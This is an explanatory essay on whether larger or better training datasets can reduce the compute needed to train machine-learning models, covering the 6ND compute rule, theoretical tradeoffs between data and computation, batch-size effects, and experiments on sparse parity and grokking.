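# Does More Training Data Reduce Training Compute, and What Would That Mean for Compute-Based Forecasts?

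## What would it mean for more data to reduce training compute?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the values of these parameters. A computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this step thousands or millions of times. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the task is to predict the next token. The loss measures prediction error on text outside the training set, so a lower loss means a better model.

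Training therefore needs two main inputs, examples and arithmetic. Researchers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one addition or multiplication is one FLOP. The total over a run is its training compute. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a survey of more than 120 systems by the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute rose about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2022. Forecasters care whether examples can replace arithmetic because many of them project AI progress from this growth. Lawmakers care because some laws place duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a set threshold, and a model that needs less compute can stay under it.

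### Counting the compute

The count starts with what one parameter does to one token. In the forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, the computer multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, because at every layer the computer has to calculate both the adjustment to the parameters and the error to hand back to the layer before. That adds four operations, for six in all. With N parameters and D tokens processed, training compute is

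C ≈ 6ND

The rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and is still the usual way to estimate training compute. For example, Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 20 epochs, or full passes, on a pool of 1 billion tokens. The model processed 20 billion tokens in total, which required 6 × 1.5 billion × 20 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single epoch would have taken a twentieth of that. Training once on 20 billion different tokens would have taken the same compute as the 20 epochs, because the formula does not include the number of distinct tokens, U.

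The rule is an approximation. It leaves out attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, put attention at usually less than 10% of total compute for the models it covered, but the share grows with the length of the passage. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should count only the active parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, needs extra terms because generating the answers takes forward passes without backward passes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates its compute this way. When a developer does not publish N and D, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware and the training time, which gives a rougher figure.

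### Three meanings of "more data"

The claim that more data saves compute can mean at least three different things, and the formula helps to separate them.

"More data" can mean that the developer has a larger pool of text (a larger U). Owning more text doesn't itself use any FLOP, since a developer with 10 trillion tokens on disk can still train on only 1 billion of them.

More data can mean that the model processes more examples, so D is larger. At a fixed model size, doubling D doubles the compute. Training can still take less compute overall if the model shrinks by enough. For example, a model half the size, trained on one and a half times as many tokens, takes three quarters as much compute. Fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from N and D, can be used to estimate whether the smaller model reaches the same loss.

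More data can also let the developer pick better examples from the pool. Neither N nor D has to grow, and the number of distinct examples the model trains on falls. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared training for up to ten epochs on heavily filtered text with training for one epoch on the unfiltered set it came from, which was ten times larger. At ten epochs, both runs process the same number of tokens. With suitable changes to the training recipe, the filtered text could give the better model. Readers could cite this as evidence that either less data or more data is better, because the model trains on fewer distinct examples but the developer needs the larger pool to select them from.

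The research literature has often blurred the distinction. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) point out that the most-cited scaling formula has a single symbol for data, so it doesn't distinguish the examples a model has seen from the distinct examples available. This caused little trouble while developers trained once through fresh text, because U and D were equal. They differ when developers repeat text or train on only a fraction of what they hold.

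### Why a larger pool cannot raise the minimum

A larger pool of data can never raise the least compute needed to reach a given performance, because the extra data can be ignored. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, imagined someone who gets a classifier with 5% error from a thousand examples and an hour of computing. Given ten thousand examples, that person can ignore nine thousand and finish in the same hour. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, summarized the argument as "If you have more data than you need, just ignore it!" Economists call this property free disposal. Whether more data lowers the minimum compute, and by how much, is an empirical question.

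The argument holds only if the developer can select data from the new pool that is as good as the old pool. If someone mixes nine thousand mislabelled examples with a thousand good ones and nobody can tell them apart, discarding nine thousand at random does not recover the original set.

Free disposal also concerns the best procedure available, and a particular procedure may do worse with more data. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found that on some puzzle-like tasks, repeating a small dataset reached a performance target with less compute than training on a large one. This is consistent with free disposal, because someone with the large dataset can draw a small random subset and repeat that.

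Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012), in *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, gave the idea a formal definition. Fix a target error. For each number of examples, take the shortest running time in which any learning algorithm reaches the target, and call the time infinite if no algorithm can. For neural networks it is natural to put FLOP in place of running time:

C*(U) = the least C with which some training procedure, limited to U distinct examples, reaches the target

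Plotted against U, this is an equal-performance curve, meaning that every point on it has the same loss or accuracy. Because of free disposal, the curve never rises as U grows. On the left it ends at the sample complexity, the fewest examples needed to learn the task with unlimited compute. On the right it levels off at the compute the task needs with unlimited data. Any compute saved by adding data comes from the curve's fall between these two ends.

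Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro derived such a curve for one simple case, a linear classifier that a computer trains by small random steps. If U₀ is the number of examples at the wall, and one drops constants and logarithms, their bound on the running time is proportional to

1 / (1 − √(U₀/U))²

With four times the minimum number of examples, the bound is four times the value it approaches as data increase. With 16 times the minimum, it is about 1.8 times that value, and with 100 times, about 1.2. Extra data therefore lower the bound a great deal when the number of examples is close to the minimum and very little when it is far above it. This is an upper bound for a linear method, so the numbers do not carry over to neural networks, but the existence of a minimum number of examples probably does. In the formula that Bryant and Liu fitted to several kinds of network, a finite number of distinct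 examples sets a limit below which no amount of compute can reduce the loss.

### Measuring the curve, and how to get it wrong

To trace the curve for a neural network, an experimenter fixes a target loss and chooses several pool sizes. At each pool size, the experimenter searches over model size, number of epochs, learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and batch size (how many examples go into each update), and records the fewest FLOPs used by any run that reaches the target. The experimenter has to redo the search at each pool size because the best settings for a small pool used many times differ from those for a large pool used once.

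In Min's runs on the 1-billion-token pool, reaching a loss of 3.0 depended on that search. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got there with batches of 64 sequences, and its lowest loss was 2.977, after 20 epochs. With batches of 512 sequences, which are closer to common practice, its best loss was 3.124, after 8 epochs. With the small batches but the text in the same order at every epoch, its best was 3.011. A model of 474 million parameters, trained with the same recipe as the successful run and at its own best batch size, reached only 3.093. An experimenter who had settled on the large batch, the fixed order or the smaller model in advance would have concluded that 1 billion tokens cannot reach 3.0, however much compute was used. A larger pool would then have seemed to make that loss reachable, when changing the settings could do the same without new text.

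Holding model size fixed makes training runs easy to compare, but it can hide the value of extra data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared training on an unfiltered pool of text with training on filtered subsets of it. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the full pool still gave worse results than four of the filtered subsets at 100 billion tokens and looked unlikely ever to catch up. Larger models did eventually do better on the full pool, and the larger the model, the earlier this happened, so testing only the smallest model would have made the extra text look worthless.

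A second common design uses every example exactly once, so D equals U times the batch size. If N is also fixed, a pool ten times larger takes ten times the compute, and the final results of such runs cannot reveal a saving even if one exists. They also cannot show whether the loss falls because the examples are new or because the training is longer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues for the second explanation in language models, on the grounds that the number of steps limits their training and the apparent effect of dataset size follows from it. Separating the two explanations requires varying U and D independently, as Bryant and Liu did by training for different numbers of epochs on pools of different sizes.

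Untuned settings can bias the result either way. Weight decay, for example, pulls a model's parameters steadily toward zero, which discourages it from memorising its examples. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared a standard strength of 0.1 with a strength of 1.0 on repeated text. The standard setting did better on small compute budgets and the stronger one did better on large budgets. The best value rose as compute grew and as data became scarcer. An experimenter who keeps the standard value throughout therefore puts small datasets at a disadvantage and overstates the benefit of a large one. Liu and colleagues' experiments had the opposite bias. They could remove the advantage of their small datasets by choosing suitable starting values or learning rates for each layer, so the ordinary settings had put the large datasets at a disadvantage.

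Studies leave settings untuned mainly because tuning takes so much compute. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) uses an existing set of language-model runs that varied batch size and learning rate, which took nearly a million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Schaipp recovered almost the same rule for the best batch size from 28% of the runs by fitting a formula that also uses the badly tuned ones. Such shortcuts may make a proper measurement practical, though a fitted formula holds only for the training recipe it was fitted to.

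### Batch size, steps and elapsed time

Batch size needs more explanation, because a saving in time can easily pass for a saving in compute. Each update rests on an average over the batch. With a small batch the average is noisy, and much of the update is wasted motion. With a very large batch the average is already close to exact, and further examples in it add almost nothing. The classic account of what lies between is by McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. Let S be the number of steps (updates) that a run needs to reach a target, and let D be the number of examples it processes on the way. Each has a minimum, and the two are related by

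(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

A run can approach one minimum only by moving away from the other. The critical batch size is D_min/S_min. At that size a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples. Suppose that a model of 1 billion parameters needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, so that its critical batch is 1 million tokens. The relation then gives these costs for the same final loss:

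| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Training steps have to run one after another, but many chips can share the work within a step. Given enough chips, the run in the bottom row finishes in about a tenth of the time of the run in the top row but uses ten times the FLOP. Larger batches therefore reduce elapsed time but not compute. The size of the data pool does not appear in the relation, where D counts examples processed, including repeats.

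McCandlish and colleagues proposed predicting the critical batch size from the noise in the updates. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly by restarting two language models from saved points with different batch sizes. They found that the noise-based estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size rose.

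The 2018 relation also implies that the smallest possible batch always needs the fewest examples. Schaipp notes that this conflicts with experience with AdamW, the usual method for turning errors into updates, where the best batch size grows with the number of tokens processed. Schaipp's fitted rule gives a best size of about 1.1 million tokens for a run of 100 billion tokens. Below the best size, a larger batch can save some compute as well as time, so the tradeoff in the table applies only above that size.

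Developers have deadlines, which limit how close they can get to the minimum compute. Min extrapolated the lowest-loss recipe for repeated text to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, and estimated that training would take about 6,100 GPUs more than 22 years. The extrapolation goes far beyond the models in the experiment, and Min offers it only as an illustration. But a company that wants its model within months will choose larger batches, which require more FLOP or result in higher loss, so the compute it reports may be well above C*(U).

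## When can extra examples provably make learning cheaper?

Theorists asked whether data can replace computation long before anyone trained a large neural network. A procedure that uses only the minimum number of examples needed to learn, called the sample complexity, often has to search through an enormous number of candidate rules. More examples might shorten the search, but proving this also requires proving that the search would be long without them.

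In this literature, "more data" means a larger pool of distinct examples, U. All the examples come at random from one source, so nobody can select better ones. The number processed, D, is whatever the algorithm needs. Running time is the number of elementary steps, so it corresponds to training compute, not clock time. For a task with n input variables, theorists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (polynomial time), and slow if its running time outgrows every such power, as 2ⁿ does.

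### Tasks built to have a gap

*Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997) first made the question precise. It defines a task's computational sample complexity as the number of examples that suffice to learn it in polynomial time. A task has a gap if this number exceeds its ordinary sample complexity, which is the number that suffices with unlimited time. The paper constructs tasks with gaps of almost any polynomial size. Part of each rule looks random to any fast algorithm that lacks a secret key, and another part encodes the key, spread thinly over many examples. A learner with unlimited time can work out the key from a few examples, but a fast learner has to collect enough examples to read it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (Servedio,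 2000) proves a gap for a simpler kind of rule, a chain of if-then tests. A learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number of examples, but under a similar assumption any polynomial-time learner needs almost n.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a learning problem from a logic puzzle with n unknowns. Each useful example contains the puzzle and a position number, and its label is the digit at that position in an encoded copy of the solution. One such example reveals the puzzle, so a learner with unlimited time can solve it and predict every label. With about n examples, the learner has seen most of the encoded solution and no longer needs to solve the puzzle. Under a strong but standard assumption about how hard such puzzles are, any algorithm with fewer than a certain fraction of n examples takes exponential time.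 Increasing the number of examples by a constant factor reduces the time to a constant multiple of n.

In all these tasks, some rule fits the labels perfectly and can gradually be worked out from them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a saving in computation without assuming a perfect rule, but their task is just as artificial because it is built from a one-way function. These results show that extra examples can save computation in principle. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the labels in ordinary datasets are not constructed to contain a hidden solution.

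### Searching a larger but easier class of rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce computation on more natural tasks, and described three techniques: using a larger class of rules that is easier to search, replacing the error measure with one that is easier to minimize, and minimizing the error less precisely. The larger class requires more examples to rule out the additional rules that fit the training data by chance.

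Their standard example is a logical formula with three terms, such as

(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₂ and x₅ and x₇) or (not x₄)

Each of the three terms can contain each of the n variables, contain its negation, or leave it out, so there are at most 3³ⁿ formulas. For n = 100, that is about 10¹⁴³. When one of the formulas fits perfectly, a standard bound puts the number of examples needed at roughly the natural logarithm of the number of formulas, divided by the permitted error. If the learner may be wrong on 5% of new cases, this comes to 330 / 0.05, or about 6,600 examples. But finding a formula that fits those examples is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a vast range of other problems that appear to have no fast algorithm.

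Multiplying out the brackets avoids this problem. Just as "(a and b) or c" is the same as "(a or c) and (b or c)", any three-term formula is equivalent to a long list of conditions of the form "u or v or w", all of which must hold. Each of u, v and w is a variable or its negation, so there are 200 choices for each and 8 million triples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give every triple two features, one for true and one for false, which makes 16 million. The formula then becomes a linear rule that counts how many of the chosen features are on and outputs yes if all of them are.

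Such a rule is easy to find. The algorithm starts with all 16 million features and removes every feature that is off in any example labeled "yes". But the learner is now choosing among 2 to the power of 16 million rules, so it needs far more examples under the same bound.

| Method | Examples needed | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Find a three-term formula | about 6,600 | no fast algorithm known; 10¹⁴³ candidates |
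| Find a linear rule over triples | about 220 million | at most about 4 × 10¹⁵ simple checks |

Dropping the duplicate and unneeded features would reduce the second count to about 18 million, still nearly 3,000 times the first. The easy method processes each example once, so U and D both rise enormously, as does the number of features. The work still falls because the algorithm no longer has to search.

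The two rows are two known ways to do the task, and either might lie well above the true minimum, C*(U), so they do not yet prove that data save computation. Decatur and colleagues had already cited such formulas in 1997 as an apparent gap, and noted that a fast method might exist that needs few examples and outputs some other kind of rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the easy method may need fewer examples than the bound suggests, because the features are so closely related.

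Another of their candidates, predicting which of two players ranks higher from noisy comparisons among n players, shows that the caution was justified. About n/ε² comparisons are enough to come within ε of the best ranking's error, but finding that ranking is computationally hard. With about n²/ε² comparisons, a computer can simply record the majority result for each pair. Daniely and colleagues report that in 2012 Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz found a fast algorithm that needs only about n log³(n)/ε² comparisons, so most of the extra data had seemed necessary for fast learning only because this algorithm was not yet known.

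### Using an easier loss function

A learning algorithm can also save computation by minimizing a different quantity from the one used to evaluate its result. Suppose a linear rule separates two classes, but the labels near the boundary are partly random. Minimizing the number of mistakes is hard because the count jumps as the boundary moves. Squared error changes smoothly, and a simple algorithm can reduce it.

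The substitute needs more examples because a guarantee about squared error gives only a weaker guarantee about mistakes. A squared error within 0.01 of the best guarantees only that the mistake rate is within 0.1 of the best, since the conversion takes a square root. The learner therefore has to bring the squared error much lower, which takes more data. Let μ be the width of the uncertain zone around the boundary and ε the permitted excess error. In the comparison by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the number of examples rises from 1/(με)² to 1/(με)⁴, while the running time falls from e^(1/με) to 1/(με)⁴. If με is 0.05, and ignoring constants, the substitute needs 160,000 examples instead of 400, and 160,000 steps instead of about 485 million. These figures also describe the best methods known at the time.

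### Optimizing less precisely

Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro studied the support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin between two classes. Their bound on running time falls as the dataset grows because of how a classifier's error divides into three parts. Approximation error is the error of the best classifier of this type. Estimation error is the error added by judging classifiers on a finite sample. Optimization error is the error added by stopping training before finding the best fit to that sample.

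Suppose the target error is 5.25% and the best linear classifier has an error of 5%. If a small dataset adds 0.2 points of estimation error, only 0.05 points remain for optimization error, so the solver has to find an almost perfect fit. If a larger dataset cuts the estimation error to 0.1 points, 0.15 points remain. The number of steps the PEGASOS solver takes is inversely proportional to the optimization error allowed, so with the larger dataset it could stop after about a third as many steps.

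The saving also depends on how much computation each step takes. PEGASOS, a form of stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the classifier using one example at a time, so a step takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the dataset. Other solvers do more work per step when there are more examples. On a collection of Reuters news articles, the solver SVM-Light took about 23 minutes with 330,000 examples and 4.4 hours with 700,000, so discarding the extra examples first would have saved time.

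PEGASOS needed fewer steps as the training set grew, both on the Reuters articles and on CoverType, another standard dataset. Near the minimum training set size, 10–20% more examples cut the running time about fivefold. On CoverType, about four times as many examples cut it tenfold. These runs took millions of steps on at most a few hundred thousand examples, so PEGASOS went over the same examples many times. A larger U reduced D while the size of the classifier stayed fixed, which saved compute.

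However, the experiment's design favoured large savings. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro set targets only slightly above the lowest error that the full dataset allowed, such as 5.25% on the Reuters articles when the minimum was 5.05%. The smaller datasets could therefore barely reach the targets, which is when extra examples help most. They also used the best margin setting for each dataset size without counting the computation needed to find it.

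### A proof for a more natural task

Daniely and colleagues were the first to prove a gap for a supervised task that was not built around a secret. The rule is a halfspace, which adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. There are n features, but at most three are active in any example, as when a search query contains three words from a dictionary. Labels may be wrong, and the learner has to come within ε of the best halfspace's error.

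With unlimited computing time, about n/ε² examples are enough. The paper's fast algorithm needs about n²/ε² examples, times some logarithms. For a dictionary of n = 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 1 million examples with unlimited time and 10 billion with the fast algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithms. A cruder fast method, which records the majority label for each possible example in a table, needs about n³/ε² examples.

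The proof that no fast algorithm can succeed with only n/ε² examples relies on a conjecture by Uriel Feige about random logical formulas made of many three-variable clauses. With enough clauses, a random formula almost certainly cannot be satisfied, but Feige conjectured that no fast algorithm can reliably tell such formulas from ones that can be satisfied or nearly satisfied.

The proof uses Feige's earlier result that the conjecture also implies hardness for formulas whose clauses are majority votes among three variables. It turns each clause into a training example and each assignment of true or false to the variables into a halfspace, which is right on the example exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause. If some assignment satisfies nearly three quarters of the clauses, some halfspace is right on that share of the examples, and the learner must do about as well. If the formula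 is random, the labels are random too, and a learner that has seen only a small share of the clauses will be wrong on about half of the rest. Checking the learner's error would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, which the conjecture rules out.

The argument fails once the learner has enough examples to see most of the clauses, because it could then memorize even random labels. The result therefore limits fast learning only when examples are few. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, even n^1.499/ε² examples are too few for fast learning. Daniely and colleagues suspected that about n^1.5/ε² would be enough, so part of the gap up to n² may exist only because nobody had found a better algorithm.

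Small changes to a task can remove the gap. For example, if at most two features are active, a fast algorithm needs only slightly more than the minimum number of examples. *Noisy tensor completion via the sum-of-squares hierarchy* describes a similar contrast in filling in missing data. Fast algorithms can complete a two-way table, such as users by films, from close to the fewest possible entries, but the known fast algorithms need many more than the minimum when the table has more dimensions.

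### When it is cheaper to discard data

Processing each example takes compute, so extra examples eventually stop reducing the total. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation* (Chandrasekaran and Jordan, 2012) analyzes this for denoising, where a learner receives U noisy copies of an unknown list of p numbers and must recover the list to a fixed accuracy. The learner knows the list has some structure. It averages the copies and then moves the average to the nearest point in a set that contains every list with that structure. The tightest such set removes the most noise but can be very hard to compute with. A looser set is easier to compute with but leaves more noise, so the learner needs more copies.

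For each task below, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants in increasing order, and the running times are for the best methods that Chandrasekaran and Jordan considered.

| Structure of the list | Set used | Copies needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix of +1s and −1s built from one vector | tightest | c₁√p | more than polynomial |
| | looser | c₂√p | p^2.25 |
| | looser still | c₃√p | p^1.5 |
| | loosest | about p | p² |
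| Matrix with one hidden block of nonzero entries | tightest | p^¼ log p | more than polynomial |
| | looser | √p | p^1.5 |
| Covariance matrix with its variables in unknown order | tightest | c₁√p log p | more than polynomial |
| | looser | c₂√p log p | p^1.5 log p |
| Pairing of the points in a network | tightest | c₁√p log p | p⁵ |
| | looser | c₂√p log p | p^1.5 log p |

In three of the four tasks, increasing the data by a constant factor is enough to reduce compute by a very large amount. *On statistics, computation and scalability* (Jordan, 2013) gives p^1.75 instead of p^2.25 for the second row, but the pattern is the same.

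The fourth row shows where the saving ends. If p is 1 million, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ignoring constants, the loosest set then needs about a million copies, and averaging them alone takes a million times a million, or 10¹², operations. The method in the row above needs about 1,000 copies and 10⁹ operations, so someone with a million copies would save compute by using about a thousand and discarding the rest. Extra data also adds work for neural networks, since training on each further token takes about 6N operations. A larger pool can help only if it saves more operations elsewhere than it takes to process the additional examples.

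### What carries over to deep networks

Most of these savings come from switching algorithms when there is more data. The learner switches from looking for a three-term formula to striking out features, or from a tight set to a loose one. Deep learning usually keeps the same algorithm. A developer with ten times as much text may change the network size, batch size or learning rate, but still trains a similar network with a similar form of gradient descent. Proving that more data makes another method usable does not show that gradient descent would need less compute.

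The lower bounds do apply to training neural networks, because they apply to every fast algorithm. If Feige's conjecture holds, no network can quickly learn Daniely and colleagues' halfspaces from n/ε² examples in every case. But these bounds describe the hardest cases as n grows, so a developer can't use them to work out whether doubling a dataset would save half the compute or none of it. Most of the other comparisons are between two upper bounds, and a better algorithm can shrink the difference, as in the ranking task.

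PEGASOS is the closest case to neural network training, because it keeps one algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. However, its analysis relies on a loss with a single valley, which neural networks do not have. Even for linear classifiers, the benefit of fresh examples depends on the algorithm and how the examples are drawn. In *Reducing Runtime by Recycling Samples*, Wang, Wang and Srebro (2016) fixed the number of training steps and asked how many distinct examples gave the lowest error. They argue that plain stochastic gradient descent does best with fresh examples throughout. They also tested SDCA, a related method that stores information about each example and uses it on later visits. With 32,000 steps on CoverType and examples drawn at random, SDCA did best with only 4,000 distinct examples, each visited eight times on average. When they instead reshuffled the data before each full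 pass, the best number rose to about 30,000.

Changing the order of examples can move the best dataset size that far even for a linear classifier, so theory alone is unlikely to establish how much compute extra examples save in a deep network. Researchers have to measure the saving, and the cleanest measurements come from small artificial tasks such as sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few hidden input bits.

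## Do neural networks need less compute when they have more examples?

In a sparse parity task, each input is a list of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k bits determine the label. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a light bulb controlled by k of n switches, where flipping any one of the k always changes the light. In the example below, n is 5 and the hidden bits are the second and the fourth.

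| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Finding only some of the relevant bits does not improve a learner's predictions. A learner that has found bit 2 but not bit 4 still predicts no better than a coin toss, because bit 4 is as likely to be −1 as +1. With n = 50 and k = 4, there are 230,300 candidate subsets. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 25 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in searching through the subsets.

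As in the theoretical work, "more data" can only mean a larger pool (U) or more examples processed (D), not better ones.

### How gradient descent finds the hidden bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of small network on this task, with up to 30 bits and k up to 4, using fresh examples at every step. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind of network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials, at batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In most cases accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly, although the weights on the hidden bits had been growing all along.

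The weights grow because the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, differs slightly between hidden and irrelevant bits. For a neuron that starts with equal weight on every bit, the difference is about 1/√(nᵏ⁻¹), ignoring constants, or roughly 0.003 when n = 50 and k = 4. A gradient averaged over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so it takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, here 125,000, to reduce the error to the size of that difference.

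Barak and colleagues prove that with a batch of order nᵏ, the hidden bits stand out after a single step. With small batches, the signal builds up over many steps. The large batch saves steps, but the network still has to process every example in it.

Adding neurons did not save compute either. Barak and colleagues varied the number of neurons in a network from 1 to 3 million on tasks with k = 3. As the network grew, the number of steps levelled off, while each step took more compute. The extra neurons mainly prevented unusually slow runs.

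Ordinary algebra can solve perfectly labelled parities with about n examples and n³ operations. The networks were probably not using this method, because they also learned when Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the labels at random, which makes the algebraic method fail.

### A lower bound for gradient descent

Edelman and colleagues prove a limit on what gradient descent can learn from given resources. Training fails if

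r × T / (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × (number of candidate subsets)

Here r is the number of parameters, although the paper's experiments use the same letter for width. T is the number of steps, and τ is the gradient error, the maximum error in any component of a gradient. δ is the maximum chance of success that the theorem allows. If the inequality holds, then for at least one hidden subset there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the parameters after T steps contain no information about that subset.

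The proof limits how much one component of a gradient can depend on the hidden subset. The square of that signal, averaged over all candidate subsets, is at most 1 divided by the number of candidates. A run computes r components at each of T steps, so the largest squared signal in the run is on average at most r × T divided by the number of candidates. If this bound is small enough compared with τ², errors of size τ can hide the signal completely. Theorists call this a statistical-query bound because it applies to any algorithm that learns only from noisy averages over the data.

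For n = 50 and k = 4, half the number of candidates is 115,150. With δ = 0.5, training fails if r × T / τ² is at most 57,575. Edelman and colleagues note that a batch of about 1/τ² examples, ignoring logarithms, gives a gradient error of τ. A two-layer network with 10 neurons has 521 parameters on this task, and one with 100 neurons has 5,201. The limit then falls here:

| Parameters (r) | Gradient error (τ) | Batch size (1/τ²) | Steps at the limit (T) | Compute at the limit (FLOP) |
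|---|---|---|---|---|
| 521 | 0.5 | 4 | 28 | 345,000 |
| 521 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.1 | 345,000 |
| 5,201 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.8 | 345,000 |

The last column applies the 6ND rule, with r for N and steps times batch size for D. It is the same in every row because r × T / τ² equals parameters times steps times batch size, or N × D. A more exact gradient or a larger network reduces the number of steps, but neither reduces the total number of operations.

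This is an inference from the formula, which Edelman and colleagues interpret differently. They count model size, steps and restarts as compute, and treat data as a separate resource that can replace compute. But the 1/τ² examples they mention are the ones used in a single step, whether that step uses a fresh batch, all of a fixed dataset or a random batch from a larger one, and processing them takes compute. The bound does not depend on the size of the pool, U, so it gives no reason to expect that a larger pool saves FLOP.

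The bound does not rule out a saving either, because it is only a minimum, and a very low one at this size. The 10-neuron networks in the paper's experiments had a budget of about 10¹⁰ FLOP, roughly 29,000 times the bound in the table. The theorem also allows for the worst possible errors, chosen to hide the signal, whereas the errors of random batches partly cancel out over many steps.

Accidental correlations cancel less well when the pool is small, which is one way that U can matter in practice. In a pool of 1,000 examples, these correlations are the same in every epoch and have a size of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, which is ten times the signal of 0.003 that a typical neuron has to detect.

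### Width against dataset size

A network can get around this if some of its neurons start with a stronger signal. Edelman and colleagues analyze networks in which each neuron starts with weight on only a few randomly chosen bits. If a neuron's bits happen to include all the hidden ones, fewer irrelevant bits interfere with its training, and it can learn the answer from fewer examples. A wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron.

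For n = 50 and k = 4, we can estimate how much extra compute a network uses when it relies on luck. Suppose each neuron starts with 17 bits. About one neuron in 97 will have all four hidden bits, and by the paper's scaling it needs about 17³, or 4,900, examples instead of 50³, or 125,000. The network can therefore use about 25 times less data if it is about 97 times wider. If every step processes the whole dataset, the wide network does nearly four times as much work per step as a narrow one with the larger dataset, so in this estimate 25 times as much data reduces compute by a factor of only about four. The estimate ignores constants and compares two methods that work, rather than the ones that use the least compute possible.

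The experiments covered far more cases and included about 200,000 training runs. Edelman and colleagues varied the dataset from 100 to 1 million examples and the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons, and trained 50 networks at each combination. Every run used batches of 32 and lasted at most 100,000 steps, so it could process up to 3.2 million examples, counting repeats. A run succeeded if its error on new examples fell to 10% or less.

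Wide networks succeeded on datasets that were too small for narrow ones. At every dataset size, more width raised the success rate or left it about the same. Edelman and colleagues also found that wider networks tended to do better on 16 real classification datasets when trained on only a small part of the training data.

The batch size in these runs was fixed at 32, so a larger pool did not increase the compute per step. Extra examples can therefore save a lot of compute where they allow a narrower network to succeed, since a network a hundred times narrower needs a hundredth of the operations per step. The saving is smaller if the narrower network needs more steps. Edelman and colleagues show that data can replace width, but they report success rates and step counts, not the minimum compute at each dataset size, C*(U). They also tuned the learning rate and the other settings on a single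 task with 10,000 neurons, then kept them for all the others.

The step counts at a fixed width are more direct evidence, since compute is then proportional to steps. Runs took many more steps near the smallest dataset that worked than with somewhat more data. For some widths, the step count rose again on larger datasets, and the dataset sizes at which success rates changed were sensitive to the strength of weight decay.

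### Grokking and the cost of too few examples

The extra steps near the minimum are called grokking. A network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking* after training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In one run on division modulo 97, the network fitted the half of the table it was trained on in fewer than 1,000 steps, but took almost a million to get the other half right.

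Power and colleagues measured how this delay depends on the number of examples. They trained networks on part of a table that lists the result of combining any two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the table has 14,400 entries. For each share of the table used for training, they recorded the median number of steps, over seven runs, that the network took to reach 99% accuracy on the remaining entries. When the share was around 25–30%, training on 144 fewer entries (1% of the table) increased the median number of steps by 40–50%.

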